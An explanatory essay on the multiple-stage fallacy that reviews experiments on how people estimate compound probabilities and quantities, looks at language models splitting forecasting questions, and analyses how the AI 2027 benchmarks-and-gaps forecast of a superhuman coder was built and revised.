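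Yudkowsky called the new version a trick based on unpacking, the effect that support theory predicts. He wrote that he could make cryonics sound almost certain by grouping the failures together and listing many separate ways to succeed. But as another commenter replied, this is also a reason to unpack both sides, and unpacking neither has its own biases.

### A true rule with doubtful inputs

Some critics object to calling this a fallacy. The chain rule is a theorem, so a tiny product can be wrong only if the list of steps or the probabilities are wrong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether the supposed fallacy was dividing an event into stages or making the particular mistakes Yudkowsky described. The name suggests that dividing an event into stages is itself the fallacy, but Yudkowsky's argument only justifies applying the name to those mistakes.

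A critic therefore has to identify a step whose conditional probability is too low, or an alternative route that is missing, because having many stages doesn't make an argument wrong. Yudkowsky didn't do this for Kaufman's post, and several commenters complained. The theorem doesn't show that a forecaster's estimate is right either, since a forecaster can multiply bad guesses correctly.

The remaining dispute is whether people can produce good enough inputs. Yudkowsky thinks they can't. He says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to. Kaufman thinks the method is generally good because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. As evidence, he mentions *conversion funnels*, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete every step towards, for example, buying a product. He says multiplying the rates for each step works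 much better than guessing the overall rate.

He gives no figures for this, and funnels are an unusually easy case. A business can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so its conditional probabilities come from observation. Silver had to imagine a Trump who had already won four stages, and Kaufman had to imagine a distant future in which dozens of things had gone right. Kaufman points out that Yudkowsky offered only two examples of the method failing, and asks for more examples of it failing or working. Settling the matter would require having people estimate the same events both ways and checking which estimates were more accurate.

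## Whether multiplied estimates are less accurate than whole ones

When a multiplied estimate is lower than a direct judgement of the same event, either could be wrong. Yudkowsky suspects the multiplied estimate, but since about 1970, psychologists have repeatedly found that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening.

### Guessing the chance that everything happens

*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an experiment in which people chose between bets on coloured marbles, and most chose the less likely bet in both comparisons. In the first, they could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble replaced before the next draw. Most preferred the seven draws, which have only a 48% chance of succeeding. In the second, most preferred the single draw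 to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reports the same pattern in choices between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman explain it by anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single draw, 90% in one bet and 10% in the other, and don't adjust it enough. School students did something similar when they had five seconds to estimate a product. Their median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

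The bets show the direction of the error but not its size. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, and Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, report numerical estimates. Fischhoff showed people three spinners like those in a board game and asked them for the chance that all three arrows would stop in the dark area. The table includes the earlier results he compares with his own.

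| Chance of each of three events | True chance of all three | Average answer | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 30% | Cohen and colleagues |
| 50% | 12.5% | 34% | Fischhoff |
| 25% | 1.6% | 11% | Cohen and colleagues |
| 25% | 1.6% | 15% | Bar-Hillel |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% | Fischhoff |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% | Fischhoff |

Only 22% of Fischhoff's participants avoided the conjunction fallacy (rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts) in all 12 sets they judged. Even those who committed it no more than twice estimated the chance of winning on all three of a set of 12.5% spinners at about 2%, ten times the true figure of 0.2%. Offering an imaginary $100 prize made no consistent difference. When other people coloured in three blank spinners to create an overall 25% chance of winning, they made each about 40% dark, which gives a 6.4% chance.

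People made the opposite error when Fischhoff asked about the chance of *at least one* success. They judged 12 single spinners fairly accurately, and those answers implied a 99.6% chance that at least one arrow would stop in the dark area. When asked for that chance directly, they said 67%, even though they expected about four of the 12 arrows to stop there, which was close to correct.

Averaging may explain both errors. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students watch a computer draw marbles from five boxes and then judge the chance of drawing particular pairs. The students' answers were 17 to 18 percentage points too high on average, and watching more draws didn't reduce this. For most of them, a weighted average of the two probabilities predicted the answers better than multiplication did. The researchers gave the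 less likely event a weight of 0.8. For events with chances of 50% and 80%, this rule gives

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

If two independent events have chances of 50% and 80%, the chance that both happen is 40%, and the chance that at least one happens is 90%. Any average of 50% and 80% lies between those two numbers, so it is too high for the first case and too low for the second. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, also found signs of averaging. Their participants very often judged "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone.

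Not everyone makes these errors all the time. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that the conjunction fallacy occurs in 80% or more of judgements about some events but very rarely in judgements about others.

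### When a lower product is a correction

Suppose someone sees three steps with a 50% chance each and guesses a 34% chance that all three succeed. Multiplying gives 12.5%, which is correct even though it looks like the multiple-stage fallacy. The guess is 2.7 times too high. For the product to be 2.7 times too low, the person would have to estimate each step at 36% instead of 50%.

Fischhoff's results don't show that whole estimates are generally too high, because his participants had the parts in front of them. Someone who wonders whether Trump will win a nomination doesn't usually start from six stage probabilities. This difference matters because people judged a small probability much better when Fischhoff showed it as one thin slice of a single spinner than when he spread it over three spinners. His results give people who have listed the steps a good reason to multiply the probabilities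 instead of guessing the answer, but they are weaker evidence about people who never make a list.

A multiplied estimate is also only as accurate as the probabilities that go into it. The students in the marble experiment had seen each box's contents sampled many times, but their estimates for single draws were still too close to the middle.

| True chance of drawing the marble | Average estimates |
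|---|---|
| 95% | 82% and 83% |
| 80% | 67% and 71% |
| 50% | 49% and 53% |
| 20% | 32% and 33% |
| 5% | 24% and 27% |

Yudkowsky described this tendency without citing a study. A few confused students could account for much of it, since an estimate of a 95% chance can be too low by much more than it can be too high, but the average would still be biased.

With inputs like these, whether multiplying is more accurate than averaging depends on how likely the steps are. For two events that each have a 95% chance, the true answer is 90%. Multiplying the average estimates gives 68%, and the averaging rule gives about 82%, which is closer. For two events that each have a 5% chance, the true answer is 0.25%. Multiplying gives 6%, which is still too high but much closer than the averaging rule's 25% or so.

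Multiplied estimates are less accurate for longer chains of likely steps. Six steps with a true chance of 95% each have a 74% chance of all happening, but an estimator who gives each one 83% gets 33%. So Yudkowsky's warning and the experiments on overestimation can both be right. Multiplying is most likely to give too low an answer when an event is probable and needs many near-certain steps, while guessing the whole probability directly is most likely to give too high an answer when several steps are doubtful.

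### Forecasters and detailed scenarios

Professional forecasters also overrate combinations. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination.

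Forecasters also gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in US oil consumption, but a 0.36% chance to that fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. In a similar test, 245 students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause. An invasion would have made a suspension of relations quite likely, and thinking about that link may have raised people's estimates for the combination. Someone who multiplied would have had to estimate separately how likely the invasion was.

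But it isn't clear which estimate was wrong. The 0.47% for the scenario may have been too high, or the forecasters who judged the suspension alone may have answered too low because they didn't think of an invasion. Suppose there was a 1% chance of an invasion and a 30% chance of a suspension if one happened. The product is 0.3%, which is below the estimate for the scenario but more than double the whole estimate for the suspension. Multiplying the probabilities along one overlooked route to an event can therefore raise the forecast for that event.

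Language models make similar errors when they answer related questions separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes such contradictions as the norm. Its example is a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. At least one answer must be wrong, but the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. The paper proposes comparing the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast.

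### The same fallacy with alternative routes

Listing alternative routes to an outcome can push an estimate towards 100%, just as listing necessary steps can push it towards zero. If six independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 98%. The table shows the result for other probabilities.

| Probability of each route | At least one of six | At least one of twelve |
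|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 11% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% |
| 15% | 62% | 86% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.98% |

With six routes to an outcome, estimating each at 15% instead of 5% makes the outcome look probable instead of improbable. If people treat 5% chances as 25%, as the students with the marbles did, six such routes appear to give an 82% chance of success instead of 26%.

Yudkowsky's other two errors have counterparts here too. Shared causes make a chain more likely than the naive product, but they make a set of alternatives *less* likely to include a success. Suppose an inventor has six possible buyers, each with a 30% chance of buying. If the buyers were independent, the chance of at least one sale would be 88%. Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the invention works, and each buyer has a 60% chance of buying it if it does and none if it doesn't. Each buyer still has a 30% chance overall,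 but the chance of at least one sale is

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁶) ≈ 50%

Each refusal should have made the inventor more worried that the invention doesn't work, and so less hopeful about the remaining buyers.

Counting overlapping routes as separate can make an estimate too high. An inventor who lists a company and its purchasing department as two possible buyers has counted one chance twice. People who want a high answer will be tempted to keep adding routes, just as a sceptic is tempted to add unnecessary steps.

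The two fallacies involve the same calculation, one in terms of success and the other in terms of failure. Kaufman's cryonics list contained 31 ways to fail, with an average chance of about 18% each. Anyone who thinks the resulting chance of revival was too low must also think the chance of at least one failure was too high.

A high total can also correct an underestimate, as it would have for the people who judged Fischhoff's 12 spinners. Tversky and Kahneman point out that underestimating such a total is dangerous in complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any one essential component fails.

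### Multiplying to estimate quantities

The most direct tests of multiplication have used quantities instead of probabilities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) randomly assigned 280 people either to guess a quantity directly or to estimate several parts that were then multiplied. The table shows how far off the typical answer was, where 2 means twice or half the true value. It leaves out a tenth problem, the number of car accidents per year, because the published error for the multiplied version is 1.9, which can't be right when a quarter of those answers were at least 20 times too low.

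| Quantity | True value | Error of direct guess | Error of multiplied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
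| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Multiplying estimates of the parts mostly improved accuracy for very large numbers and mostly reduced it for smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement for the large numbers, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of at most about fourfold. The gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance.

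MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that multiplying estimates helps only when the answer is very uncertain and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, so size probably isn't the real cause. The parts weren't easier to estimate for the number of Argentine immigrants. People disagreed about each part as much as about the answer, and their errors in the parts weren't independent. For wheat, the parts were easier and multiplication worked well.

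The multiplied estimates weren't systematically too low. At least three quarters of them were too high for wheat, shoes and immigrants, and none of the ten problems had as many as three quarters too low. At least three quarters of the direct guesses were too low for four problems: the coin, the area of the United States, car accidents and trousers.

These results don't apply directly to probabilities. An estimate of how many shoes a person buys can be too high by any amount, but an estimate for a step with a 95% chance can't be more than five points too high. Chains of likely steps therefore have a source of downward bias that quantities lack. MacGregor and Armstrong do suggest, without having tested it, that tiny probabilities, such as the chance of dying from botulism next year, could count as extreme values, so multiplication might help there as well.

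### Language models that split questions

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times in different ways, which makes it easy to compare forecasting methods. They usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

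Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different instructions. Asking the models to break the event into parts raised the Brier score by 0.007 compared with asking only for a probability, and asking for a Fermi estimate raised it by 0.008. Neither difference was statistically significant.

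The average forecasts are more directly relevant to the multiple-stage fallacy. They were 46.0% with the instruction to break the event down, 45.6% with the Fermi instruction and 45.3% with the plain question, so splitting the questions evidently didn't lower the answers. This isn't a strict test, because the models were free to list parts and then choose a final number without multiplying anything.

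Two instructions that called for conditional reasoning made the forecasts significantly worse. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a starting probability in light of evidence, raised the score by 0.030. In a second study, the models had to think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a forecast. This raised the score by 0.023. The average forecast with that instruction was 50%, higher than any average reported for an individual model, so here too the problem wasn't that splitting made events look improbable.

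More recent models have done better with subquestions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used GPT-5 to write three to five subquestions for each of 500 forecasting questions, research them and forecast the answers. Gemini 3 Pro then read all this and forecast the main question. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 when it had only the research on the main question. The score improved in 94.4% of random resamples of the data.

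The model used the subforecasts only as background reading, so this success isn't evidence for multiplying. It may not be evidence for splitting either, since the model also received more research, some of it two days newer. A fairer comparison would have given the baseline the same amount of extra research on the undivided question.

In the same study, the models' average forecasts without subquestions were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened, which suggests that whole forecasts can be too high. Bosse and colleagues noticed that large institutions that had announced a plan almost never carried it out within the next three months. Such plans usually need several approvals, and each can cause a delay. A forecaster who listed these approvals might well have given a lower, more accurate forecast.

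Some newer systems do multiply, but in a different way. *AuditForecast*, the method in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), starts with a probability and adjusts it for each piece of evidence:

new odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Each likelihood ratio, LR, is the probability of seeing that evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. The ratio can be above or below 1, so multiplying by more ratios doesn't automatically lower the answer.

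But the formula assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is known. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and three news reports each have a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the odds by all three ratios gives 2 to 1, or 67%. If all three reports copied the same source, they should count as one, which gives 33%. Ignoring a shared cause here exaggerates the evidence, whether it is for or against the event.

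### Whether there is a general bias

None of this shows that multiplied probabilities are too low in general. Silver's forecast is a poor test because people singled it out after it had failed. If a forecaster correctly gives a 2% chance to each of 50 events, one of them will happen on average, and a critic can point to that one afterward. AronT, who believes the method gives systematically low answers, had seen several people claim that experience proves this but hadn't seen good evidence.

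Some testimony supports the method. The Good Judgment Project was a research programme that ran large forecasting tournaments and identified people with exceptional records. Someone who had made predictions for it said, in a comment reproduced under Yudkowsky's post, that the top forecasters used the method "all the time" and that nobody seemed to think it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, and good forecasters may adjust a product that looks wrong before they submit it. Still, the account is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody should ever reason this way.

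Tournaments have also collected forecasts of conditional probabilities, the inputs that Yudkowsky most distrusts. The forecasting platform Metaculus posed about 60 conditional questions in its *Conditional Cup* between October 2023 and December 2024. Forecasters had to predict an outcome both if some other event happened and if it didn't. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* evaluates 2020 forecasts of five US indicators, including GDP and COVID deaths, made on the assumption that Trump would win or lose that year's election.

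Only one of the two assumptions comes true, so only half of such forecasts can be scored. These forecasts can show how well people predict what follows from an imagined event, but they don't test a whole chain of steps.

A dataset that could settle the question would contain hundreds of events that each seem to need between three and ten steps. The researchers would have to choose the events and write down the steps before anyone knew the outcomes. They would then randomly assign forecasters to one of three tasks:

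- judge each event as a whole, without seeing the steps
- read the steps and then judge the whole
- give each step a conditional probability, which a computer multiplies

Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of multiplying from the effect of reading a list. The events should include both likely and unlikely ones, since the marble experiment suggests that the bias may reverse between them. The researchers should also record how often events happened by an alternative route, without one of the listed steps.

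The necessary sample size depends on how rare the events are. If multiplied estimates averaged 5% for events that really happen 10% of the time, about 185 unrelated events would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If they averaged 1% when the true figure was 2%, detecting it would take nearly 1,000. Checking the later steps separately would take even more events. If each of six steps has a 50% chance, only one chain in 32 reaches the last step, so 1,000 chains would test it about 31 times.

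Writing that many questions by hand would take a lot of work, but Bosse and colleagues have largely automated the process. Their system produced 1,499 questions and later determined the answers with about 95% accuracy, and they suggest extending it to conditional questions. People would still need to check the rare events, because a 5% error rate could hide the difference between 1% and 2%. The forecasters would have to include both people and language models, because the two may not share the same biases.

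## Adding up the steps to an AI milestone: the AI 2027 forecast

Some forecasts of AI progress add up stages the way a project plan adds up tasks. One of the best known came out with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 by a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In the story, AI takes over first the coding and then the research at a leading AI company during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, and Nikola Jurkovic wrote a supplement estimating when AI will take over the coding.

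*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI that can do the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies at that speed for each of its research engineers. One of their two models extends a single trend. The other, called *benchmarks and gaps*, is a decomposed estimate, and Lifland gives it much more weight.

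### The benchmark and the gaps

The model begins with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A typical task is to make machine-learning code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic call the benchmark saturated when an AI averages 1.5 on five of the tasks, which they think is about what the best human could score with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

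An AI that scored 1.5 would still be far from able to replace a company's engineers, because the tasks are short, self-contained and automatically scored. So the model lists the remaining gaps and estimates how many months each would take to cross if AI kept improving at its 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates. The table shows the medians in months.

| Gap | What the AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
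|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
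| Cost and speed | Do all this cheaply and 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything not listed above | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

An AI's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, measured by how long they take a person. The gap in time horizon is the only one the model calculates from a trend. Lifland's central guesses are that the time horizon will be about 2.7 hours when RE-Bench is saturated, that it has to reach about 90 hours, and that it will double every three months. Closing the gap would then take five doublings, or 15 months, and the uncertainty around these guesses raises his median to 18 months.

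The other durations are judgements backed by varying amounts of evidence. The allowance for unknown gaps, in the last row, has the least. Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasons for their figures, and the reasons printed for FutureSearch's 14.7 months are the same as those under feedback loops. The allowance adds 10% to Jurkovic's other gaps, 15% to Lifland's and 25% to FutureSearch's.

### One path by hand

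Lifland's central estimates give a date in four steps.

He gave an 80% chance that RE-Bench would be saturated between September 2025 and January 2031, which is 5 to 69 months after April 2025. The model uses a lognormal distribution, whose median is the square root of 5 × 69, or 18.6 months. The median date for saturation is therefore October 2026.

The gaps then take 42.5 months at the 2024 pace. But the pace increases, because AI helps with the research. In the model, half of AI progress comes from adding computing power, which AI doesn't accelerate, and half comes from better algorithms, which it does. Lifland's median is that AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.17 times as fast when the benchmark is saturated and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. If x is the fraction of the gaps already crossed, the overall pace is

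pace(x) = (1 + 1.17 × 7.26ˣ) / 2

This rises from about 1.1 to about 4.8. Averaged over the whole path, each month of progress at the 2024 pace takes 0.51 calendar months, so the gaps take 21.7 months instead of 42.5.

Finally, companies have better models internally than the ones they have released, which brings the date forward by about 1.2 months. The total is

18.6 + 21.7 − 1.2 = 39.1 months

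which gives July 2028. The same calculation with Jurkovic's figures gives June 2027. Without any research speedup, Lifland's path would end in spring 2030.

The median in Lifland's published results was December 2028, five months later than the date calculated by hand. Adding medians would be expected to give too early a date when the ranges are as wide and lopsided as his (the feedback-loop gap has an 80% chance of taking between 0.8 and 45 months). Lifland and Jurkovic avoided this mistake by simulating thousands of paths. They also assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps' difficulties. With that correlation, the median for all the gaps together is about 52 months, and using 52 instead of 42.5 in the hand calculation gives December 2028. The exact match is partly luck, because the hand calculation ignores the slower growth in computing power and research staff that the model assumes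 from about 2028.

Making this list moved two of the forecasters' estimates in opposite directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for human-level AI from 2027 to 2028, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him. Lifland's median had moved from 2035 to 2032, in part because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. In the experiments on listing, naming the parts usually lengthened people's estimates, which matches Kokotajlo's change but not Lifland's.

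### Gaps that nobody listed

A gap missing from the list adds no time to the forecast, like the painter's trip to the shop. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, argues that such omissions are a standing problem with the method because people have poor intuitions about which abilities a job requires, and they notice new gaps each time AI closes the known ones. One possible omission it names is the ability to come up with new ideas or research directions. It adds that AI companies train their systems to do well on benchmarks, so abilities that no benchmark measures probably improve more slowly.

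Lifland replied under the post that a superhuman coder doesn't much need new ideas, and that AI can already produce them to some extent. The definition supports his first point, since it covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them. On the track record, he answered that it had usually been clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding. But he accepted the warning, noting that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

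The chess example supports the critic more than Lifland acknowledges. People who thought chess required general intelligence didn't expect AI to still be far from that goal after solving chess. The size of the allowance for missed gaps depends on how often forecasters have missed them and how long those gaps took to close, but neither side measured this.

In the model, an extra month of gaps, at the 2024 pace, delays Lifland's date by about half a month. The unlisted gaps would have to take about 40 months, slightly more than all six named gaps together, instead of 5.5 to move the median from December 2028 to the middle of 2030.

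In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of both models. Most of it concerns the shape of the time-horizon trend, which matters less in this model than in the simpler one. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. This speedup makes a large difference over many doublings, because the horizon becomes infinite in a finite time, but over the five doublings in Lifland's central case it shortens the gap only from 15 months to about 12.

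The physicist's main objection to the other gaps was that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them. Lifland and Jurkovic partly agree. They describe each gap as a forecast that a future test could settle, but say no such test exists yet.

The physicist also found an inconsistency in the engineering-complexity gap. Lifland estimated it as two doublings of three months each, then halved the result. But three months is the model's doubling time at the start of the time-horizon gap, and if doublings speed up, they should be faster by the end of that gap. The physicist calculated a doubling time of 1.2 months by then, after eight doublings. Lifland's central figures imply only five doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 1.8 months and reduces the engineering-complexity gap from 3 months to 1.8. Correcting the inconsistency therefore shortens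 the total by only about a month.

Another criticism was that the benchmark stage has little effect on the forecast. The write-up shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicts saturation in 2026, but the simulation uses dates the forecasters chose by judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the physicist a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed that it might be better to remove RE-Bench. They said it was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's data on time horizons. They still considered the forecast the best one available, and defended including factors with little data behind them.

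### Whether the gaps overlap

Adding the times needed to close each gap would make the total too long if AI companies closed several gaps at once. For example, a company can train its AI on large codebases or vague instructions before the AI can handle month-long projects.

The model's definitions address this. Each milestone includes everything in the one before, plus one more requirement, so an AI can't reach them out of order. Each gap is only the time still needed after the previous milestone, and progress made in parallel should already have shortened it.

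This works only if the forecasters discounted enough. In his feedback-loop estimate, Lifland thought that removing automatic scoring from RE-Bench would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is vaguer still. He then discounted the result by multiplying it by 10% to 50%, because an AI that can complete very large projects must already cope with a lot of poor feedback. The middle of the resulting range is about 4 months, but the range he used, calculated by the language model o3-mini, has a median of 6 months.

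Without the last discount, the gap would be about 19 months, slightly longer than the time-horizon gap. A company working on both at once would close both in about 19 months if progress on one didn't help with the other. The model adds 18 and 6 to get 24 months, so the discount removes most of the double counting in this case, though perhaps not all of it.

Under the extreme assumption that every gap closes in parallel and the longest takes 19 months at the 2024 pace, the path calculated by hand ends in July 2027, a year earlier than before. The true effect of overlap must be smaller, partly because the last gap to close would often be one that took longer than its median. It is also hard to work on lowering the cost in advance, since nobody can make a superhuman coder cheaper before one exists.

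Jurkovic raised the possibility that the cost gap is already closed when AI reaches it. Developers may always keep their models cheap to run, in which case the first one able to do the work would be affordable immediately. The forecast's model can't represent this because it draws each of the later gaps from a lognormal distribution, which never gives zero, so every gap on the list adds some time. This is the same mistake as including an unnecessary task in a plan, and with seven gaps it could happen several times.

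### What the revisions changed

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, which moved its median from December 2028 to March 2030. None of the changes described in Lifland and Jurkovic's appendix added or lengthened a gap. The largest change added about eight months by assuming that each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. New assumptions about the growth of research staff and computing power added about six months, and several smaller changes partly cancelled each other out.

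The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) dropped the list of gaps. It uses the trend in time horizons and the resources that go into AI research to predict when an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, will arrive. With Lifland's median inputs, it puts the older milestone, the superhuman coder, in December 2031. The simpler of the two AI 2027 models had given January 2027 if doublings sped up and September 2028 if they didn't, so the new date is three to five years later. The table breaks down the five-year difference.

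| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

This delay isn't evidence that the list of gaps was too short, because it is measured against the model that had no such list. The benchmarks-and-gaps model had already given December 2028, and the delay from that date is about three years. The biggest cause in the table is also a change in how fast AI progresses between milestones, not in the number of milestones.

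Part of that change came from fixing a bug in the old models that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. The fix accounted for about half of the reduction in those intermediate speedups. The physicist had noticed a symptom of the problem. When run backwards, the old formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was well over 50% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic believed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. According to the critique, removing the speedups from the original gaps model moved Lifland's median four years later. A mistake in this one part could therefore shift the date more than leaving out any of the smaller gaps.

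The old models did leave out the computing power that experiments need, though, and they implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder. The AI Futures Project says it hadn't realised it was making that assumption. Checking the list of gaps for missing items would have revealed neither problem, because neither is a stage that AI has to pass through.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the December model to fewer parts. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. The model also uses deliberately conservative assumptions, so this result doesn't show that simpler models give later dates.

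### Allowing for unknown factors

In April 2025, all three forecasters gave later overall dates than their benchmarks-and-gaps results. Lifland moved from 2028 to 2030, Jurkovic from 2027 to 2028, and FutureSearch from 2032 to 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, which explains FutureSearch's longer forecast, says that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. These adjustments are added on top of the row for other gaps, and they cover missing stages, mistakes in the model, and outside events such as political or economic trouble.

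Lifland wrote in December 2025 that he was glad he had made the adjustment, since 2030 now seemed more accurate to him than December 2028. He also adjusted the new model's median for the automated coder, from late 2030 to mid-2032. He said he was allowing less for unknown problems this time because he and his colleagues had tested the new model better. The total adjustment was still about a year and a half, but it also covered a possible shortage of training data.

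It was too early to treat his satisfaction with the first adjustment as evidence, because no superhuman coder had arrived. He was comparing an old forecast with a newer one, and the newer forecasts soon changed again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

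In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again and found another omission. Researchers who discover a better algorithm have to train a model with it before they benefit, and the earlier version had allowed no time for this step. The omission mainly affects how quickly AI improves *after* it automates coding, so it doesn't show that the forecast for the automated coder was too early.

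Brendan Halstead responded by adding a margin for similar steps that nobody had thought of. He included a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the period between the automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. He also lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. One of his reasons for caution was that AI's judgement and reliability, which he called "epistemics and alignment", might hold back automated coding even after its technical skill was sufficient. This looks very much like the kind of new gap that *Comments on AI 2027* predicted. The 2025 list doesn't name it, although the feedback-loop gap may cover some of it.

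Lifland again argued for adjusting towards later dates, while Kokotajlo made almost no adjustment. The August update estimates the automated coder's arrival from three trends: time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI's help. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He moved his median one month earlier because of a separate comparison with the AI 2027 story.

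The uplift method is close to a whole estimate, and its simplest version has only three inputs. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 times and guessed that the automated coder would correspond to 20 times. The uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and puts the automated coder around May 2028. Nobody has to list the gaps, because if vague instructions or unreliable judgement slow engineers down today, the measured uplift is already lower. The method would still miss an obstacle that only becomes important later.

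Agreement between the three trends is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts. One person chose the inputs for all three, which feed into the same model of how computing power and research staff drive progress. If that model leaves something out, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Intuition also plays a large part. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters guessed that, apart from the explicit inputs, the biggest reason Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates differed was how far off the automated coder felt to each of them.

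### How the forecast compares with events so far

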